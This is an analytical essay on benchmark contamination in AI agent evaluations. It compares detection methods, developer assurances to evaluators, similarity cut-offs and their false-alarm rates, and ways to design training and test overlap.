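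The experiments with Min-kNN Distance don't include long agent tasks. The closest evidence is on short coding problems, where the method had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.80 for maths on the same model. Zhang and colleagues think code is harder because the same problem allows more varied solutions. ML research tasks allow even more variety. The test would also need a lot of compute, up to 57,600 GPU-hours for 32 attempts of 24 hours at each of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. The attempts would contain long stretches of command output, so the edit distance between them might be a poor measure of how much the agent's approach varies.

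### Comparing solutions with the reference

Another approach is to check whether a model reproduces the known answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes doing this for three versions of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. A Claude-based auditor compares each of the model's patches (proposed code changes) with the official patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model memorised the fix. The auditor treats distinctive comments as evidence, along with matching code where the bug could have been fixed in other ways, but is told to discount overlap that any competent solution would have. A separate rule flags comments that largely match the official ones.

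If any attempt at a problem by any of the compared models looks memorised, Anthropic removes that problem for all of them and recalculates the scores. It repeats this at every cut-off for what counts as memorised. At the reference cut-off of 0.7, the filter removes 8 to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 9.5 to 24.4 percentage points before filtering, shrinks by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement, although it thinks Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder problems.

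The result is good evidence that copying official patches explains little of the lead, but much weaker evidence about practice in environments. A reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to see the official patch, because its reward can come from running tests. An agent that had practised the same bug could arrive at its own fix, and the auditor would see nothing suspicious. Trying every cut-off doesn't solve this, because almost all of them would keep a practised problem whose patch looks original.

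*SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, has the same limitation. Agents' patches overlapped little with the reference patches, with scores of 0.10 and 0.16 on two measures for Claude Opus 4.7. The low overlap is evidence against word-for-word recall, but not against the models having trained on the tasks.

Other tests look for knowledge that a model shouldn't have yet. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts reveal a bug report piece by piece, without sharing any of the code, and check whether the model mentions details they haven't revealed. A similar test could use the leaked data field in MLE-bench's pizza-request competition. An agent that named the field before opening any files would clearly have prior knowledge, though it might have read about the leak rather than practised the task.

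Evaluators can also test for memorisation by changing the questions. Anthropic found that most question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, appeared in its pretraining data. It then altered 100 items so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memorised answers probably added little to their original scores. Outsiders can run this test on any model they can query. But a model trained on similar questions would do well on both versions, so this test can't detect resemblance between training environments and evaluation tasks either.

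The contamination section of the Mythos Preview card doesn't cover any ML research evaluations. Patch comparison would be harder to apply to these evaluations because many research tasks have no single reference solution. The nearest equivalent is Chan and colleagues' plagiarism check on MLE-bench.

### Asking the developer

Evaluators who have a working relationship with a developer can ask it directly about training. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's progress report for June to August 2025, OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR confirmed that the published evaluation leaves out the checklist's specific language, so the public can't see exactly what METR asked.

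METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a fuller summary of OpenAI's assurances. They include:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities that METR measured fitted the trend expected from the increase in training compute.
- OpenAI had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically.
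- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

None of the published assurances is about training on tasks like METR's. One of the assumptions they support, that no training would "otherwise cause the result of METR's evaluation to be misleading", is broad enough to include such training, but the specific statements under it are about suppressed capabilities and hidden reasoning. METR received further details that it didn't publish, so it may have asked about similar tasks privately.

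The gap makes sense because METR wanted an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do. It therefore worried mainly about scores that were too low, whereas practice on similar tasks would usually make them too high.

In the same report, METR says it expects SWE-bench Verified to be "quite similar to tasks the model will have been directly trained on". This is probably a reasonable guess, given how many environments consist of bug-fixing tasks, but METR gives no measurement of the similarity.

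For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from a newer questionnaire that METR had developed for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's account of the Sol evaluation doesn't list the questions. The risk report's executive summary says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information about their models' capabilities, their internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress, but it doesn't mention how training tasks compare with evaluations.

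These answers also depend on trust. METR did not independently verify the assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI had to approve both model reports before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. The companies could not veto the risk report, but they could redact their own information or leave the project without public notice.

Answers to more specific questions would be easier to check. An evaluator could ask which MLE-bench competitions share data with any training environment, and supply hashes of the test photographs and table rows. The developer could search its environments for matches on its own computers and report the number for each competition, without revealing the environments. An outside auditor with access to the files could repeat the search.

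## Is there a threshold between legitimate practice and near-duplicate training?

Nobody has found a similarity score that separates legitimate practice from training on near-duplicates. Developers use cut-offs to decide which tasks to delete, read or report, but they don't appear to have chosen those cut-offs by measuring how much the flagged tasks raise a benchmark score.

### The cut-offs in use

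| Cut-off | Used by | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared 13-gram | Ivison and colleagues | The task counts towards a reported percentage |
| Any shared 14-gram | *CalibForge* | Removal |
| 5-gram Jaccard similarity of 0.30 for instructions or 0.45 for test code, combined with structural evidence | *CalibForge* | Removal |
| Cosine similarity of 0.75 between chunks, or n-gram overlap of 0.5 | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Referral to a model judge |
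| Judge's category 4 or above | Aggarwal and colleagues | Both tasks go into training, or both into testing |
| Judge's severity 3 or above, with a contaminating label | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Removal |

These cut-offs reflect the consequences of a mistake as well as the degree of similarity. A false alarm at NVIDIA's referral stage leads to one extra call to its judge, whereas CalibForge loses a training task. Aggarwal and colleagues delete nothing, so their judge's false alarms do little harm.

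Even a single project can treat the same kind of match differently. *K2-Horizon* searched its data for items from 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. This protects the reported scores, but anyone who tests the models on any of the other 190 benchmarks needs to know that the matches are still in the data.

### Why the numbers don't convert

A cut-off on one measure can't be converted into a cut-off on another, because the measures don't rank pairs of tasks in roughly the same order. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, four parts of CTC-Bench have exactly the same instructions as the training tasks, so the Jaccard similarity of the instructions would be 1. But a judge who saw that the search material was different could reasonably call the tasks different. Conversely, NVIDIA removed translated maths problems that shared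 almost no n-grams with the originals.

The same cutoff can also vary in accuracy on the same measure. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) checked 16 collections of maths problems for reinforcement learning against six benchmarks, using the same small embedding model as NVIDIA. One of its rules flagged any pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, along with close word matches. In one sample, 72% of that rule's flags were wrong, whereas NVIDIA reports no false alarms at 0.85.

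The choice of harmless pairs probably explains much of this difference. NVIDIA took its pairs from other benchmarks and reports results at thresholds that flag none of them. Xin's pairs had already come up in a search for similar problems, so they were much harder to tell from duplicates.

The choice of embedding model matters too. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of the AI models that developers use to build other models, counts NVIDIA's embedding filter as a dependency for this reason.

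### Has anyone tied a cut-off to scores?

The closest attempt concerns pretraining text. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, measured how much of each benchmark question appeared in the pretraining data of seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. They then tried different cut-offs $t$ for calling a question contaminated and calculated an "estimated performance gain":

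$$\text{EPG}(t) = A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}}(t)$$

Here $A_{\text{all}}$ is the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark and $A_{\text{clean}}(t)$ is its accuracy on the questions the cut-off leaves unflagged. If a model scores 60% overall and 57% on the unflagged questions, the gain is 3 points. On this approach, a good cut-off picks out the questions on which the model has an advantage.

The best cut-off varied with the model and the benchmark, partly because larger models benefited more from contamination. A cut-off that suits one model may therefore be wrong for its successor. The method also can't prove that contamination caused the advantage, since questions that are common on the web may be easier.

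Three other studies divided or filtered training data by similarity and compared the resulting models:

- *EnvScaler* (2026) used synthetic environments for tool-using agents. It compared the half most similar to a benchmark's environments with the least similar half and a random half, and concluded that gains did not depend mainly on similarity.
- *To See is Not to Master* (2026) describes a method for teaching models to use private code libraries. Removing the training samples closest to the benchmark gave almost the same scores as removing an equal number at random.
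- *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* split synthetic text at a cosine similarity of 0.35 to problems in GSM8K, the school maths benchmark. Models trained on either side improved almost identically.

These results are evidence against setting the threshold at a low similarity score. They don't show what a better threshold would be, because the studies mostly compared loosely related material with even less related material. If scores jump only when training includes near-duplicates, these studies could easily have missed the jump.

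### What a screen flags when near-duplicates are rare

Suppose a developer has 2,000 environments, of which 20 are near-duplicates of evaluation tasks. A screen catches 90% of the near-duplicates and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 18 near-duplicates and 99 harmless environments, so only 15% of its flags are right. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of environments are near-duplicates, and the screen catches a fraction $r$ of them and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the others, then

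$$\text{fraction of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. With invented but plausible rates, the trade might look like this:

| Cut-off | Near-duplicates caught | Near-duplicates missed | Harmless environments flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (95% caught, 20% wrongly flagged) | 19 | 1 | 396 | 5% |
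| As above (90%, 5%) | 18 | 2 | 99 | 15% |
| Strict (60%, 1%) | 12 | 8 | 20 | 38% |
| Very strict (30%, 0.1%) | 6 | 14 | 2 | 75% |

Deleting everything the loose setting flags would waste a fifth of the environments. The 90% screen looks good if a person reads each flagged environment instead. At 20 minutes each, checking its 117 flags would take 39 hours, compared with 667 hours for all 2,000 environments.

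Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per environment also requires a much lower rate for each pair of environment and evaluation task. If each environment is compared with 75 tasks and errors are independent, the rate per pair can be only about 0.07%.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common near-duplicates are. MLE-Dojo's 150 training tasks include 38 MLE-bench competitions. The 90% screen would flag about 34 of those and 6 other tasks, so 85% of its flags would be correct. *K2-Horizon* reports a contamination rate of at most 0.026% of documents in any data source. At that rate, the same screen would raise more than 200 false alarms for every true match.

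False alarms on this scale occur in practice. The decontamination filter for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open language model, removed 60,367 of the 346,751 examples in one multilingual dataset, and the model's developers attribute most of these removals to false positives.

Xin's results show the trade-off with real data. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems without seeing the similarity scores. The second of two samples came from three collections that were not in the first.

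| Rule | Duplicates caught, second sample | Flags that were right, second sample | Flags that were right, first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine at least 0.80 | 99% | 16% | 5% |
| At least 0.85 | 97% | 28% | 11% |
| At least 0.90 | 88% | 67% | 22% |
| At least 0.95 | 63% | 82% | 21% |
| At least 0.98 | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Model judge for unclear cases | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The share of duplicates caught is measured only among those the initial search found. At a cosine cut-off of 0.95, 82% of flags were right in one sample and 21% in the other, so a developer who tuned the cut-off on one collection could be badly wrong about the next. Before seeing any labels, Xin set a target of 90% correct flags in the first sample, counting uncertain cases as wrong. No cosine cut-off came close to that target. The judge-based rule reached 81% by this stricter count, and 94% in the second sample.

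Xin also checked every suspected match for 80 training problems. The 0.80 cut-off would have removed 59 of them, 52 wrongly.

However, what counts as a false alarm depends on where one has already drawn the line. Xin treats a problem with the same template but different numbers, and therefore a different answer, as harmless. NVIDIA's judge labels almost exactly this case "method leakage" and can have the problem removed. Under NVIDIA's definition, some of Xin's false alarms might be correct detections.

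### A line at shared test content

The simplest threshold allows any resemblance as long as the environment contains no test examples, labels, answers or copied problem statements. Anyone with the files can check most of this using hashes and source records, and two careful checkers should usually agree. This threshold also lets developers train models on an evaluation's format.

The software agents trained by Mehta and colleagues fit this rule, since they practised the formats of two benchmarks but none of the test tasks. The researchers also collected every training task before four of their six test benchmarks were released, so copying from those four is very unlikely. Release dates are weaker evidence against copying for MLE-bench, because its competitions are older than the benchmark.

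This line's main weakness is that it allows new versions of the same problem. A developer could comply by having a language model rewrite every evaluation task with new data. On MuSR, the murder-mystery benchmark, training on new stories with the same underlying logic raised scores about as much as training on exact copies.

The rule should also cover test content that guides training even if the model doesn't train on it. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* found a Nemotron training configuration that uses a split of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench for validation, and the model's evaluations also include LiveCodeBench-style results. Choosing between versions of a model by their score on test questions can inflate that score even if the model never trains on those questions.

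### A functional line

Another option is to draw the line at semantic duplicates, which *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* defines as pairs where learning the training task is enough to solve the test task. This definition best matches the worry about scores. It covers translations, rewordings and larger tasks that contain the test task, and it ignores shared boilerplate.

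A test based on what "suffices" is difficult to apply because the answer depends on the model being trained. A strong model might need one worked example where a weak model needs fifty, so the same environment could be a near-duplicate for one and ordinary practice for the other. A judge has to guess which it is from the descriptions of the environment and the evaluation task.

The threshold can also flag material that any good training should include. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues found a function that flattens a nested list, which duplicates an exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. A developer could hardly teach a model Python without such exercises.

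ML tasks have the same problem. A standard program that fine-tunes an image classifier will produce a reasonable submission for many of MLE-bench's image competitions, so under a loose functional test they are nearly all duplicates of one another. SandMLE's road-damage task passes a test for shared content with the wildlife competition it came from, but whether it passes a functional test depends on how much of the program an agent would have to change and how good the result has to be.

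Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing embedding thresholds with a small, openly released model that scores whether two items are semantic duplicates, and they have trained first versions. Such a model would make these judgments cheaper and easier to reproduce, but a developer would still need to choose a cut-off score.

### A line relative to the benchmark's own tasks

A third approach is to check whether an environment is closer to an evaluation task than the benchmark's other tasks are. Hu and colleagues made this comparison for shared words in TEV. *MathAgent* makes a related comparison between its training problems and other training sets.

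A relative threshold is attractive because it adjusts for shared format and vocabulary, which vary widely between benchmarks. *MemRL* (2026), a study of agents that learn by storing past attempts in memory, reports a similarity between tasks of 0.518 within ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 0.308 within the coding benchmark BigCodeBench. A similarity of 0.45 would therefore be unremarkable for ALFWorld but high for BigCodeBench.

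This relative threshold is most permissive for repetitive benchmarks, where practice on similar tasks may help most. In *MemRL*, memory raised success by 17 points on ALFWorld and by 10 to 11 points on two less repetitive benchmarks. These gains involved no training of the model, and a few benchmarks can't establish a trend, but the gains on MuSR's untouched half also suggest this. A newly written MuSR-style mystery would be no closer to the test items than they are to each other, so the threshold would allow it.

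### No line, only a distribution

Developers could instead publish the whole distribution of similarity scores and leave readers to choose a cut-off. *OpenMobile-2* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps, comes close to doing this. It reports the highest cosine similarity between each training goal and any instruction in the matching benchmark. For one benchmark, MobileGym++ Bench, the results were:

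| Training goals | Number | Mean of highest similarities | Highest of all | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For imitation | 3,916 | 0.504 | 0.861 | 88 (2.25%) |
| For reinforcement learning | 2,475 | 0.562 | 0.862 | 151 (6.1%) |

The table lets readers apply their own cut-off. No goal reaches 0.9, but 151 reinforcement learning goals reach 0.7 and would merit review at that cut-off. The table also shows that the reinforcement learning goals are closer to the benchmark, which a report of only "no contamination found" would have left out.

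The distribution of similarities is more useful alongside scores. *CrossEnv* (2026), which generates tasks that span several environments, divides 71 test tasks into four groups by their similarity to the training instructions and measures the gain in each. With about 18 tasks per group, only large differences would be detectable. A developer could also report the benchmark score after excluding every evaluation task with a training match above 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on, much as Anthropic did for memorised patches.

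Someone still has to decide what to delete before training. Readers may not be able to interpret a cosine similarity of 0.7 without examples, and a developer can choose the measure that gives the most favorable result. *CrossEnv* acknowledges that instruction similarity alone can't establish that an environment is new.

A developer could combine these approaches by banning shared test content outright, having a judge apply the functional definition to the closest remaining tasks, and publishing the distribution with the benchmark's own internal similarity for comparison. Readers could then see how the developer handled the difficult cases, though this would not settle them.

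### What if practising common tasks is the aim?

Spiesberger and colleagues consider a more basic objection, that perhaps developers no longer need models that generalise to unfamiliar tasks and should instead train on every common task. On this view, if customers want sales forecasts, an agent that has practised thousands of forecasting tasks is a better product, and it makes little sense to remove useful practice just because it resembles a benchmark.

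Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid aim but argue that developers who pursue it should say so, because people usually interpret benchmark scores on the assumption that the test is separate from the training. They add that a model that interpolates very well between familiar tasks may still fail on unfamiliar ones.

The score then measures how well the model handles a known range of tasks. For routine data science, that may be what a buyer wants to know. It is less useful for judging whether an agent could speed up AI research, which includes problems that nobody has solved. A developer can train on whatever tasks are useful and still keep a separate test, less similar to those tasks, for judging research ability.

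### Designing what training and test tasks share

The difficulty with most benchmarks is that nobody planned what their tasks would have in common with the training tasks. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) design this overlap deliberately in *GDPevo*, a benchmark released in August. They argue that gains may reflect memorisation when the training and test tasks are nearly identical, while unrelated training tasks may teach nothing that helps with the test.

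GDPevo has 240 business tasks in 24 groups. Each group has one shared environment, such as a medical records system, with five training tasks and five test tasks. The pipeline that builds them works as follows:

1. It breaks a workflow into small rules that the company made up, such as which customers get priority or when an invoice expires. A model can't know these in advance.
2. It scatters the rules across the five training tasks, so each one reveals only some of them.
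3. It recombines them in the test tasks. One test task might need both the priority rule and a blacklist rule, although no training task used them together.

An AI agent then tries out each group. Without training, it should score roughly 40 to 60% on the test tasks. Training should add about 10 to 30 points, and the final score should stay below 80%. The agents in the main experiments learn by writing reusable instructions for themselves, so the model's weights don't change. Training improved their scores by up to 16.44 points, but the scores remained far below the 91.6% reached by an agent that had been told all the rules.

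This design can help separate transferable knowledge from reuse of a template. Copying a training answer won't work, and because a program grades each requirement separately, a researcher can see whether the agent applied a particular rule. But the training and test tasks share an environment, so learning where its records are could account for part of the gain. A fairer comparison would train another agent in the same environment on tasks that reveal none of the tested rules.

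Zhou, Liu and colleagues also tested the learned instructions on other groups, where the company's rules do not apply. Agents that had learned from correct answers tended to overfit and could get worse, while those that had learned from the scores of their own attempts, which is closer to reinforcement learning, transferred more reliably.

The size of the gains is less informative, because the pipeline keeps only groups in which training helps by about the intended amount. The rules are also useful only within one invented company. An ML version could plant several hidden patterns in generated datasets, as SandMLE does with one, and recombine them in the test tasks.

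### Many environments, each below the cut-off

GDPevo also shows how a collection can prepare an agent for a test task even if no single environment would. Let $R$ be the set of things an agent must know to solve a test task, and let $S_i$ be what environment $i$ teaches. A check of one pair at a time looks for the largest single overlap, but the agent learns from all the environments together:

$$\text{best single coverage} = \max_i \frac{|R \cap S_i|}{|R|} \qquad \text{combined coverage} = \frac{|R \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n)|}{|R|}$$

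If a test task needs four rules and each of four environments teaches a different one, each environment covers 25% of the rules, but together they cover 100%. Similarly, ten environments could each contain a different tenth of the photographs in MLE-bench's cactus test set. Each would pass a check that allowed up to 20% overlap, but together they would contain the whole test set.

Most of the checks in the first table would miss this because they assess each pair separately. Aggarwal and colleagues' groups don't solve the problem either, because they link only tasks that already belong to a flagged pair.

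*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) sets limits for a whole collection. In its experiments, agents select training data and can audit it against eight benchmarks of questions about images. If at least 10% of items match exactly, or 20% are near-duplicates, the agent must revise its selection. At half those rates, it gets a warning. But a selection with 4% exact matches still counts as clean, and partial matches don't count, however many there are.

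Adding up specific content across a collection would be better than adding up every shared phrase. Singh and colleagues found that the longest single match was generally a better guide to inflated scores than all the matches combined, because the combined figure can include stock phrases from many unrelated documents. A developer could instead count how many of a competition's test photographs appear anywhere in the training environments, or list the techniques a task requires and check which ones the environments teach.

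Covering every required technique wouldn't show that the practice was illegitimate, since a good course also covers everything in its exam. Covering all the test photographs and their labels would, because that knowledge is of little use outside the benchmark.
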